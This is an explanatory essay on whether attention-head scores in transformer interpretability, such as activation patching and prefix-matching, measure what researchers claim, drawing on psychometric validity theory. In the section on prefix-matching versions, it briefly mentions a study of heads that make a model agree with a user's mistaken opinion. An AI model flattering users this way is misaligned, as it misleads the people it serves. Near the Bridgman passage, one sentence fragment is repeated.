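# Whether Head-Level Attribution Scores Measure What Interpretability Researchers Claim

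## Attention heads, their scores and the claims built on them

An attention head is one of many small parallel units inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It moves information from earlier words of a text to later ones. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers still use as a test case, has 144 heads; large models have thousands. Researchers studying how a model arrives at its output often begin by giving each head a score. Some scores describe where the head attends, and others measure how much the output changes when the researchers alter the head. From the score they infer what the head does or how much it matters. It is hard to judge whether the scores support those inferences without some idea of what a head computes.

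### What a head computes

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls the running vector at each token position the residual stream. Every attention head adds its output to this stream, as does every MLP block, the other kind of unit in a layer, which processes each position separately. Because units can only add to the stream, a later unit can remove an earlier unit's output only by adding the negative of that output.

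After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an "unembedding" matrix, which yields one raw score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is therefore *e* raised to the difference between their logits, so adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities.

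A head has two jobs. It has to choose where to attend, and it has to write something. For the choice, it multiplies the residual stream at the current position *i* by a query matrix Q, and the stream at each position *j* up to and including *i* by a key matrix K. The dot product of query and key measures how well the two positions match, and a softmax over all *j* turns the matches into attention weights Aᵢⱼ that sum to one. For the writing, a value matrix V extracts something from each attended position and an output matrix O puts it back into the stream:

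output at *i* = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · O V xⱼ

Q and K affect only the attention weights, and V and O affect only the information the head passes on from the words it attends to. Three heads can therefore attend to the same word, and one may copy it, another may suppress it, and a third may pass on only its position.

Heads in the same layer run in parallel and their outputs add together, which is why it makes sense to score them one at a time. But a head in a later layer reads a residual stream that earlier heads have changed, so a head may affect the output partly through later heads.

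### John, Mary and the heads of GPT-2 small

The standard test case, indirect object identification (IOI), comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The model reads an unfinished sentence, such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to", and has to supply the indirect object, here "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small ranked the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

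A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one left over. Wang and colleagues reported a circuit of 26 heads that does roughly this. Later papers often discuss five of its classes of heads. In the usual notation, 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

| Class | Heads | Attends from → to | Reported role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | two heads | second "John" → first "John" | signal that "John" has occurred before, and where |
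| Induction heads | two heads | second "John" → the token after the first "John" | give the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | last token → second "John" | steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | last token → "Mary" | copy the attended name to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | last token → names | lower the logit of the attended name |

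The circuit also contains previous-token heads, which the induction heads rely on, and eight backup name movers. The researchers were surprised to find the backups. When they disabled all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated.

### Three families of score

Attention-pattern scores come directly from the attention weights A. For example, the name movers place an average weight of 0.59 on the indirect object in IOI sentences. The prefix-matching score, which measures attention to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, is also an attention-pattern score. These scores take little compute, but they do not use the model's output.

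In 2019 that gap became the subject of an open dispute. Researchers had been presenting the words with the largest attention weights as the reasons for a model's decision. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this assumption on text classifiers and question-answering models. In their recurrent networks, the weights correlated only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, such as the change in output after deleting the word. They could also substitute quite different weights and get the same answer. For one negative film review, the model attended to "waste", but replacing its weights with ones centred on "was" produced an essentially identical prediction. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the rest and checked whether the decision changed. In their main model, it stayed the same for more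 than 84% of the documents in each of four datasets.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that the swapped-in weights prove little, because Jain and Wallace had searched for them separately for each input and had not shown a trained model that produces them. Wiegreffe and Pinter regarded attention as *an* explanation, which need not be the only one. They also found that weights from a trained network improved a much simpler model that sees each word in isolation, so the weights do hold some information about which words matter. They did, however, find the evidence for the weak correlations convincing.

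The disputed results all came from small networks without the stacked heads of a transformer, so they do not transfer directly to GPT-2. The method used to settle the dispute did transfer. If an attention pattern cannot show what the model uses, researchers can change something and observe the effect. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces the practice of intervening on heads back to this exchange.

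Direct logit attribution scores heads without intervening on the model. The final residual stream is a sum, so the logit difference is nearly a sum too, with one term per head. A head's term on the IOI sentence is the dot product of its output at the last position with the unembedding vector for "Mary" minus the one for "John". The term is in logits and is positive if the head favours "Mary". The sum is only approximate because the model rescales the stream just before unembedding, and Wang and colleagues warn that their own projections are not properly scaled for this reason. A larger limitation is that the score captures only a head's direct effect on the logits. An S-inhibition head works by changing where the name movers attend, and the projection of its own output does not include that effect.

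Intervention scores do capture such indirect effects. The simplest intervention is ablation, which replaces a head's output with something uninformative to see how the model's behavior changes. Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they replaced the output with zero, perhaps because later units depend on the head's usual average. They instead used the head's average output over similar sentences with three unrelated names.

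A more targeted method goes back to *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, in which Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) studied gender bias. After "The nurse said that", their example model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to 13.1. To measure how much of that increase passes through one component, they leave "nurse" in the text but set the component to the value it would have had with "man". The resulting change in the ratio is the component's indirect effect.

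Activation patching is this idea in general form. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, break it into three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher stores the output of every head.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher records how far it now prefers "Rome" to "Paris".
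3. In the patched run, the model reads the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one head's output with the stored value from the clean run.

If the patched run moves back towards "Paris", the head evidently carries something that distinguishes the two prompts. The usual score divides the recovery by the total damage: (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted), where each term is the "Paris" logit minus the "Rome" logit. If this difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and −2 after patching, the head has restored 2 of the 8 lost logits and scores 0.25. Repeating the patched run for each head gives a score for every head in the model.

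The procedure also works in reverse, with corrupted activations pasted into a clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that pasting clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a head is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while pasting corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Either way, the score reflects only what differs between the two prompts. Patching the Colosseum prompt with activations from a prompt about the Louvre highlights the heads that handle the landmark, while using activations from an Italian translation highlights those that register the language.

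A refinement called path patching restricts the change to chosen connections. Wang and colleagues used it to separate the heads that affect the logits directly from those that act through other heads. This is how they worked backwards from the output to the name movers and then to the S-inhibition heads.

### Four claims

A researcher with one of these numbers in hand may want to assert any of four things about a head:

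1. *Pattern:* the head attends in this way.
2. *Dependence:* the model's behaviour on these prompts depends on the head.
3. *Operation:* the head performs this operation, such as copying the name it attends to.
4. *Generality:* the operation explains a general ability of the model.

Each claim needs more evidence than the one before it, but does not always imply it. For example, a behaviour can depend on a head whose attention pattern nobody can describe.

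Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give "What does this head do?" as an example of a question with no well-defined target. Any of the four claims would count as an answer. They sort evidence using the statistician Judea Pearl's ladder, whose rungs are, from the bottom, associations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about a particular case. Evidence from one rung does not support claims on the next. Pattern scores are on the bottom rung and ablations are on the second. Ablating a circuit supports the claim that this ablation changes behaviour on the prompts tested, but it does not show that the behaviour happens only in that circuit. They complain that papers regularly describe associations in causal terms. The ladder helps less with operation claims, which need a description of the head's inputs and outputs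 in addition to any causal effect.

The induction heads in the IOI circuit show that heads can pass on different information with the same attention pattern. On repeated random tokens, these heads attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence and raise its logit. In the John and Mary sentence they attend the same way, but the rest of the circuit uses their output for the position of the first "John". Wang and colleagues tested this by patching in outputs from other sentences, for the induction and duplicate-token heads together. Altering the position signal produced at least 88% of the drop they got from patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name while keeping its position produced less than 8%. They say they did not work out how the heads convey the position.

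### One head through all four

Head 10.7 has been examined more thoroughly than almost any other. It was first reported because its dependence score had the wrong sign. When Wang and colleagues patched its direct path to the logits, the model's preference for "Mary", the right answer, went up, so the head normally works against that answer. Like a name mover, it attended to the names. The researchers then simulated the head attending fully to a single name and checked which logits moved. For true name movers, the attended name was among the five most promoted tokens over 95% of the time. For 10.7 and the other negative head, they flipped the sign of the output and got 98%, against 12% for an average head. This supports the operation claim that the head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, at least when that is a name. They could only speculate about why a model would have such a head,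 suggesting that it hedges against confident mistakes.

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied the same head outside the IOI task, on OpenWebText, a replication of GPT-2's training data. They propose that when earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, head 10.7 attends back to that token and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for instance, earlier layers predict "love" again, and the head suppresses it, which raises the probability of "war".

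They supported each part separately. To test attention, they gave the head a query that represented a predicted token and checked which token in the vocabulary it matched best. For 95.72% of tokens, the best match was the token itself. To test the head's output, they checked which tokens it suppressed most when it attended to a given token, and for 84.70% of tokens, the attended token was among the top ten. Because weights can mislead about behaviour on real text, they also looked at cases in OpenWebText where the head attended strongly to a token. That token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of those cases.

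In their most demanding test, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head does except the proposed mechanism. They measured how far this shifted the model's output probabilities and compared it with the shift from replacing the head's whole direct contribution by its average. The stripped-down head preserved 76.9% of the effect. This strongly supports an operation claim and, unusually, also quantifies how much of the head's effect is still undescribed, which is nearly a quarter. They also say that they cannot predict exactly when, or how strongly, the suppression switches on.

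The broader claims are that copy suppression improves the model's calibration (how well its confidence matches its accuracy) and that it accounts for part of self-repair, the tendency of later components to compensate when an earlier one is disabled. When no name mover predicts "Mary", the negative heads have nothing to suppress, so they stop pushing that prediction down, which offsets part of the damage. The two negative heads account for 39% of the self-repair in the IOI task. That figure comes from one task in one small model, so it supports a much narrower claim than the word "self-repair" might suggest.

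"Negative name mover" was an accurate label for what head 10.7 does to the names John and Mary, but on ordinary text the head lowers the model's prediction error. The patching score correctly measured the head's effect on one contrast between two names. It would have been wrong to infer from this that the head hurts the model.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) makes a much broader claim. It proposes that induction heads may supply most of the in-context learning in large models, meaning the improvement in prediction as a text gets longer. The paper calls its evidence strong and causal for small attention-only models, where ablating the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. It reports no ablations for its full-scale models. The main evidence there is that heads with high prefix-matching scores appear during the same short stretch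 of training in which in-context learning sharply improves. The paper also offers a rival explanation, that the model may at that point be learning to chain units across layers in general, with induction heads as only one of the results. If so, prefix-matching scores would rise at the same time as an ability that other heads largely supply.

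## What makes a score valid in psychology

Psychological test scores raise the same kind of doubt as prefix-matching scores. Psychologists cannot observe anxiety or intelligence directly, only answers to test questions, and a score can correlate with the property they care about for an unrelated reason. In the 1950s they worked out what evidence would justify claiming that a score measures such a property. Much of their reasoning also applies to attention heads, but some of the calculations don't carry over because heads differ from people.

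### Evidence for a property nobody can see

The older way to check a test was to correlate its scores with an agreed outcome that the test was meant to predict. An employer doesn't care why a block-handling test works as long as it picks out good workers. Anxiety has no such agreed outcome, and Cronbach and Meehl addressed this harder case in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They called the property behind a score a construct, meaning an attribute that psychologists postulate and expect to show up in test performance.

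Their hypothetical example is a test, X, that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when an experimenter tells them they have failed a psychology exam. The correlation needs no further justification as a fact about sweating, but a claim that X measures proneness to anxiety has to be checked against other explanations. For example, X might measure academic ambition, and ambitious students might take failure badly. The psychologist therefore compares X with other measures and finds that it correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with how far painful electric shocks disrupt a student's thinking, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. It has almost no correlation with social class or vocational aims, which is evidence against the ambition explanation. The anxiety interpretation is well supported if the current theory of anxiety can explain the positive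 correlations and does not predict correlations with social class or vocational aims.

Cronbach and Meehl call the theory around a construct a nomological network, a set of laws that connect constructs to one another and to observations. A construct gets its meaning from its place in this network. Temperature shows how a network can grow. People first judged heat by touch, and a mercury column roughly agreed with them. The column proved the better measure because observers agreed on its readings and melting points became regular. By the time kinetic theory explained why mercury expands, nobody would have used touch to correct a thermometer.

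A failed prediction alone doesn't show whether the test fails to measure the construct, the theory is wrong, or the experiment was poor. Cronbach and Meehl let researchers revise the theory, but only if they then test the revision on new data. They also give more weight to successes on very different kinds of prediction than to many successes on similar ones. McDougall and colleagues' account of head 10.7 is persuasive for this reason, since a flaw in their analysis of its weights would not necessarily affect their results on ordinary text.

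Cronbach and Meehl thought that researchers could usually only put bounds on a test's validity, not combine all this evidence into one coefficient. Suppose that a test of creativity correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge. Squaring the correlation shows that at least 16% of the test's reliable variance is unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with performance on laboratory puzzles that demand some creativity, then probably at least 36% of the variance reflects creativity. The true share would then lie between 36% and 84%.

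They also changed what the word "valid" applies to, writing that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Samuel Messick's influential 1989 account made validity a judgement about interpretations of scores and the actions people base on them. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, whose current edition was issued in 2014 by the American Educational Research Association and two partner bodies, call the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect. Evidence that a mathematics test places pupils in the right course does not show that it is fit for judging their teachers. Similarly, evidence that a patching score supports a dependence claim about a head does not show that it supports an operation claim.

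The Standards name two ways an interpretation of a test score can go wrong. The test may leave out part of the construct, as an anxiety test does if it covers only bodily reactions, or something irrelevant may affect the score, as when a science test is hard to read. Head scores can have both faults. An attention-pattern score leaves out what the head writes, and a zero-ablation score is affected by an irrelevant factor, the loss of the head's usual average output.

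### Whether the property has to exist

In *Validity and Truth*, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh argued that it is muddled to call an interpretation of a score valid, because calling "IQ scores measure intelligence" valid adds nothing to calling it true. They preferred to call the test valid if the statement is true, and to treat how anyone finds out as a separate question.

Whether a score is valid depends on what "measures" means. In classical test theory, an observed score is a true score plus error, and the true score is the average a person would get over endless repetitions of the test. If the construct is just this true score, every test measures its own construct perfectly, and no two tests measure the same one. Borsboom and colleagues describe this as a consequence of operationalism, the doctrine that a concept is no more than the procedure for measuring it. If measuring means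 correlating, almost everything measures almost everything else to some degree. Latent variable models are stricter. They require the expected score to rise with one underlying dimension and, once that dimension is fixed, to depend on nothing else. Borsboom and colleagues concluded that neither logic nor data force a choice among these meanings.

*The concept of validity* (2004) defines a test as valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. On this view, a rich network of correlations may be good evidence that a test is valid, but it cannot make the test valid.

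Patching does not meet this standard just by being a causal method, though interpretability researchers may think it does. It measures the head's effect on the output, whereas Borsboom and colleagues ask whether the attribute causes the score. Suppose the attribute is "copies names to the output". An S-inhibition head gets a high patching score on the John and Mary sentences without having that attribute, because it steers the heads that do. The score is therefore not a valid measure of copying, even though the head's causal effect is real.

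### Two traits measured in two ways

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that a test score always reflects both a trait and the method used to measure it, and that a researcher with only one trait or only one method cannot separate the two. They therefore asked researchers to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and report all the correlations in a table.

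Take anxiety and diligence as the traits, and a questionnaire and teachers' ratings as the methods. The correlations here are invented:

| | Anxiety, questionnaire | Diligence, questionnaire | Anxiety, ratings | Diligence, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, questionnaire | (0.90) | | | |
| Diligence, questionnaire | 0.35 | (0.85) | | |
| Anxiety, ratings | **0.55** | 0.15 | (0.80) | |
| Diligence, ratings | 0.10 | **0.50** | 0.30 | (0.85) |

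The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, which show how well each measure agrees with a repetition of itself. The bold numbers compare two methods of measuring one trait. Campbell and Fiske set four requirements:

1. The bold values should be clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing. This is convergent validity. Here they are 0.55 and 0.50.
2. Each should exceed the correlations between different traits measured by different methods, here 0.15 and 0.10.
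3. Each should also exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method, here 0.35 and 0.30.
4. The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods the researcher uses. With two traits there is hardly a pattern to check, so this needs at least three.

Requirements 2 to 4 concern discriminant validity. Good data can fail the second, even though it looks too easy to be worth stating. Campbell and Fiske reanalysed ratings of 124 trainee clinical psychologists, which they considered typical of the best personality ratings available. Trainees' ratings of their own assertiveness correlated 0.46 with their teammates' ratings of it, but 0.48 with the teammates' ratings of how talkative the trainees were.

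Reliability and validity both consist of agreement between measurements. Campbell and Fiske put them at opposite ends of one scale. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between two attempts by methods as different as possible. Some comparisons fall in between. Agreement between two halves of a questionnaire is slightly closer to validity than agreement between two sittings of the whole questionnaire, because the halves contain different questions.

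Convergent validity also takes less work to show than discriminant validity. Agreement between two clearly distinct methods is enough to show convergence, but discrimination can always be tested against another trait. A measure of social poise, for example, may be easy to distinguish from a measure of taste for art but hard to distinguish from one of leadership.

### How a shared method produces agreement

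A simple model shows what happens when method matters more than trait. Let each standardised score be

score = √0.2 · trait + √0.6 · method + √0.2 · error

where the trait, method and error terms are independent and each has variance 1. The trait then supplies 20% of the variance and the method 60%. Suppose also that the two traits have nothing to do with each other. The expected correlations depend on whether the methods are related:

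| Comparison | Unrelated methods | Methods correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same trait, same method (reliability) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Same trait, different methods | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Different traits, same method | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Different traits, different methods | 0.0 | 0.3 |

A researcher who uses only the questionnaire gets a respectable reliability of 0.8 and finds a correlation of 0.6 between anxiety and diligence, but the questionnaire produces that entire correlation. Adding a second method helps less if the two methods share a bias. In the right-hand column, the methods agree at 0.5 about the same trait, and 0.3 of that comes from the shared bias. Only the last row shows this, so readers of a paper that reports a single agreement figure could mistake the full 0.5 for convergence.

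Campbell and Fiske found throughout the literature that two traits measured by the same method often correlated more strongly than one trait measured by two methods. In one study of rats, hunger and thirst correlated 0.87 when both were measured with an activity wheel, about as high as the wheel's test-retest correlations (0.83 for hunger, 0.92 for thirst). Hunger measured with the wheel and hunger measured with a different apparatus correlated only 0.48. In another study, people's attitudes to their fathers and to their bosses correlated 0.64 when both were measured by interview, but attitudes to the boss measured by interview and by checklist correlated −0.10. The study found no stable attitude to the boss that a general attitude to authority could explain, even though the interview correlation seems to confirm such an attitude.

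If two methods disagree, neither may measure the trait, or only one may. Campbell and Fiske allow for a third possibility, that the trait is not a single thing. This possibility deserves attention when two measures of a head's "importance" diverge.

### Heads in place of people

Applying the matrix to a language model means replacing people with attention heads. The traits become tasks, such as completing the John and Mary sentences and making verbs agree with their subjects, or roles, such as copying names. The methods become scoring procedures. Each correlation is then computed across the model's heads, of which GPT-2 small has 144.

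Campbell and Fiske place agreement between two measures on a scale from reliability to validity, depending on how different the methods are. Attribution patching is a fast estimate of activation patching, so a high correlation between the two falls near the reliability end and shows that the estimate is good. A correlation between activation patching and a score computed from the weights alone, without running any text through the model, would be better evidence that both measure something real about the head.

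In some respects, interpretability researchers have an easier job than psychologists. Cronbach and Meehl ranked retesting after an experimental intervention above waiting and retesting, but psychologists could rarely intervene on the attribute itself. One psychologist relied on patients who had undergone brain operations. They did worse on his maze test but no worse on verbal tests, and he argued from this that the maze measured planning. An interpretability researcher can alter any head, observe the result and restore the head. But many head scores are themselves computed by intervening on the head. Researchers who find heads by activation patching and then confirm their importance by more activation patching repeat the measurement without validating it.

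Other psychometric ideas are harder to apply to attention heads. Given the same prompt and weights, a model computes essentially the same activations every time, so a plain retest would give an uninformative reliability close to 1. A useful retest needs a fresh sample of prompts. Heads also affect one another's scores, which people taking a test normally don't. The backup name movers matter much more after someone disables the primary ones, so a head's importance depends partly on the state of other heads.

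The distribution of scores also affects how closely two methods appear to agree. Campbell and Fiske warned that correlations shrink if the people in a sample are too alike, and most heads score near zero on any given task. Suppose two methods both give the same four heads of GPT-2 small a score of about 1, in the same order, and the other 140 heads get unrelated noise around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation is about 0.92, almost all of it due to the four heads. Spearman's correlation, which uses only the rank order, is about 0.08, because the order of the other 140 heads is random. Both figures are correct, but Pearson's here reflects whether the methods find the same large effects, while Spearman's reflects whether they rank all the heads alike. Restricting the comparison to heads already in the circuit removes the noise but also narrows the range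 of scores, which lowers the correlation again.

Discriminant validity also needs care. If a score picks out the same heads for two tasks, it may be responding to something generic, such as the size of the heads' outputs, or the model may really use the same heads for both. Campbell and Fiske's advice to include traits that should in theory be independent helps separate these explanations, but researchers seldom have a theory of which tasks should share heads.

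An operationalist would object to asking whether a score measures something beyond itself. The physicist Percy Bridgman held in 1927 that two sets of operations strictly define two concepts, which should have two names. On this view, "the change in logit difference when the head's output is replaced by its average on these prompts" is a complete concept, with no hidden importance behind it for the number to get right or wrong. This is often reasonable for dependence claims, since the researcher may only want to know the effect of that intervention. But when two ablation methods rank the heads differently, the operationalist has to say that they measured different things, and can't call either one "importance". The operationalist also can't call a head a name mover, because using that label means predicting what the head will do under tests nobody has run yet.

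Campbell and Fiske's reply to Bridgman was practical. They asked for some convergence between distinct operations, though not a perfect match, because researchers who use a single method cannot tell the trait from the quirks of the method. Comparing operations lets researchers discover that a measure is wrong, which strict operationalism does not allow.

leaves the researcher a way to find out that a measure is wrong, which strict operationalism does not.

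### Proposed thresholds for circuits

The fullest attempt to apply these standards to neural networks is Mechanistic Validity, a website whose pages name no author and whose measurement page dates from May 2026. To assess claims of the form "component C implements computation T in model M", it sorts existing measurements, without introducing new ones, under five headings (construct, internal, external, measurement and interpretive validity). It then rates each claim by the heading where its support is weakest. On the dispute with Bridgman, it takes a position it calls moderate realism, which holds that circuits are real structures, instruments are fallible, and disagreement between instruments is informative. It presents the induction head as an example of a construct with a well-developed network of predictions.

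The site also proposes numbers for agreement between methods, for telling tasks apart, and for the reliability standard. These come mainly from its pages *F03 — Convergent Validity*, *F04 — Discriminant Validity*, and *Measurement Validity*, respectively.

| Quantity | What it compares | Cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | one score on two equal samples of prompts | at least 0.7 |
| Spearman correlation | two methods' rankings of heads on one task | strong above 0.8, weak below 0.5 |
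| Cohen's kappa | two methods' decisions on which heads are in the circuit | substantial above 0.6, poor below 0.4 |
| Jaccard similarity | heads in both circuits, divided by heads in either | strong above 0.6, a warning below 0.3 |
| Ratio D | agreement across tasks against agreement across methods | strong above 0.6, weak below 0.3 |

Kappa corrects for agreement by chance: κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. The correction matters because most heads are outside any circuit, so two methods can agree on most heads by chance. In an example on the site, patching finds the 26 heads of the John and Mary circuit, and an imaginary weight-based method finds 24, with 20 in common. The Jaccard similarity is 20/30, or 0.67. The two methods agree on 93% of all 144 heads, but they would agree on 71% by chance, so kappa is 0.76.

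The ratio D is the site's summary of discriminant validity:

D = 1 − r_disc / r_conv

Here r_disc is the correlation between one method's scores on two tasks, and r_conv is the correlation between two methods' scores on one task. If a method picks out the same heads whatever the task, r_disc is as large as r_conv and D is zero. When r_conv is positive, Campbell and Fiske's third requirement is equivalent to D > 0. The anxiety questionnaire in the invented matrix has D = 1 − 0.35/0.55, or about 0.36, which would be moderate by the site's standards.

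These cut-offs are conventions that the site does not derive from data on heads, and they are not always consistent with each other. The text calls a D above 0.5 good, but the table puts the cut-offs at 0.3 and 0.6. Two scores that just pass the reliability standard, at 0.7 each, would fall short of the cut-off for strong convergence. Under classical test theory, they could not be expected to correlate above √(0.7 × 0.7) = 0.7 even if they measured exactly the same thing. The site also describes a score with reliability below 0.7 as more noise than signal, but by its own formula, true variance divided by total variance, that is true only below 0.5.

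Because D is a ratio, it can also be high when both correlations are low. If two methods correlate at only 0.10 on the same task and one method's scores correlate at 0.02 across tasks, D is 0.8, which counts as strong discrimination between tasks even though the methods' scores barely correlate on either one. Anyone who reports D should therefore also report both correlations, and preferably the whole matrix. Campbell and Fiske did not reduce the matrix to summary statistics because they thought that was neither necessary nor appropriate at that stage. They wanted researchers to use the matrix to decide which methods to replace and which concepts to sharpen.

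Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists test their measures against a nomological network, as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, and that the construct validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown. Interpretability researchers have one control that psychologists lack. They can compute the same score on a model with the same architecture and random weights, a baseline requested on the site. If the score is nearly as high there as in the trained model, it cannot be measuring anything the model learned.

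## The prefix-matching score

Researchers usually find induction heads with the prefix-matching score. They give the model a string of random tokens followed by the same string again, and measure how strongly each head attends from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first. The tokens are random so that a head can attend to the right token only by using the repetition, not grammar or meaning.

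### Calculating the score

Suppose the model reads *N* random tokens and then the same *N* tokens again. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, define a head's score as

I = 1/(N − 1) · Σ aᵢ,ᵢ₋ₙ₊₁ (with n = N), summed over i = N + 1, …, 2N − 1

where aᵢ,ⱼ is the attention weight from position *i* to position *j*. The token at position *i* first occurred at *i* − *N*, so position *i* − *N* + 1 holds the token that followed it. The sum leaves out the final position, 2*N*, because its target would fall in the second copy.

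Take *N* = 4 and the sequence "lamp seven blue run lamp seven blue run". Only three attention weights count towards the score. For two invented heads they might be:

| From | To | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| second "lamp" (position 5) | first "seven" (position 2) | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| second "seven" (position 6) | first "blue" (position 3) | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| second "blue" (position 7) | first "run" (position 4) | 0.70 | 0.03 |
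| **Score** | | **0.80** | **0.06** |

Suppose head B puts most of its attention on the earlier occurrence of the same token, as the duplicate-token heads in the John and Mary circuit do. It detects the repetition as well as head A does, but it scores close to zero because its attention falls one position too early.

A head that spread its attention evenly over all available positions would score (1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7)/3, or 0.17, which is higher than head B's score. This baseline shrinks as the sequence gets longer, to about 0.014 for 50 tokens and 0.0007 for 1,000, so a score of 0.1 is below the baseline in this example but far above it on a long sequence.

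### Versions in use

The details vary between papers. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) uses the score to choose which heads to disable. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the heads that make a model agree with a user's mistaken opinion are ordinary induction heads. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) looks for the training data that causes particular heads to form.

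| Study | Tokens | Copies | Sequences | Heads selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosbie and Shutova | 50 random, without the most and least common 4% | 4 | 5 | top 1% or 3% |
| Chen, Ying and colleagues | 50 random, from the middle of the vocabulary | 2 | 30 | top 5%, if also in the top 5% for copying |
| Chen, Luo and Pan | 8 to 20 random | 2 | 100 | mainly the strongest head in each model |
| Bajaj and colleagues | 1,000 common | 2 | 1 | the top 1 to 300, in order of score |

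Several of these differences could change which heads count as induction heads. For example, the target is 49 positions back when the repeated sequence has 50 tokens, and 999 back when it has 1,000. A head that detects only nearby repetitions would pass the short test and fail the long one.

The choice of tokens could also matter. Common words bring back some of the associations that a random order should remove, and very rare tokens may have hardly appeared in training. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) avoids such undertrained tokens by shuffling the tokens of real documents. The number of sequences affects only the noise in the score, so it should matter mainly for heads near the cut-off.

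Normalisation can have a larger effect. Dividing by a head's total attention changes nothing if the total covers every position, because attention weights sum to one. It changes the score if the researcher leaves out the first token, where many heads place attention that has little effect on their output. Feucht and colleagues account for this by multiplying each attention weight by the length of the value vector at that position and rescaling the results to sum to one. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the first token, whose value vector has length 0.1, and 0.2 on the target, whose value vector has length 1. Its ordinary score is 0.2, but its value-weighted score is 0.2/(0.08 + 0.2), or about 0.71.

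The number of induction heads also depends on the cut-off. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 heads, so taking the top 1%, 2% or 3% gives 10, 20 or 31 induction heads. Some heads always qualify under a percentage cut-off, even in a model with random weights, whereas none may qualify under a fixed threshold.

Figures from two of these papers are hard to reconcile. Crosbie and Shutova found that about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B score 0.3 or higher, with some as high as 0.98. Bajaj and colleagues studied the later Llama-3.1-8B and report a mean of 0.34 over all heads, with a standard deviation of only 0.05. They remark that most heads have similar scores. Those figures imply that no more than about 2% of the heads could score zero, yet any head that attends mainly to the first token or the previous one should score close to zero. A longer sequence should lower the scores if anything, so the two calculations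 may differ in a way the published formula doesn't show. A threshold of 0.3 would select about 31 heads using Crosbie and Shutova's scores and probably most heads using Bajaj and colleagues' scores, though both sets of scores might still rank the heads similarly.

Bajaj and colleagues also used frequent English words in their recall experiments, and they say they do not know whether other tokens would give different results. Researchers could easily find out by computing several versions of the score on one model and comparing the resulting lists of heads.

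### The missing half of the definition

Earlier work had used "induction head" for a loose cluster of behaviours. Olsson and colleagues replaced this with a two-part definition and tested both parts on repeated random tokens. The head must attend to the token that would come next if the sequence repeated (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). They defined the heads by behaviour because analysing the weights is much harder in large models with MLP blocks.

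The prefix-matching score does not measure copying, the second part of what an induction head does. Crosbie and Shutova argue that the score is enough, citing earlier work in which high prefix-matching scores were specific to induction heads, while less relevant heads also copied well. But they add in a footnote that the score is a proxy and that identifying a true induction head requires mechanistic verification.

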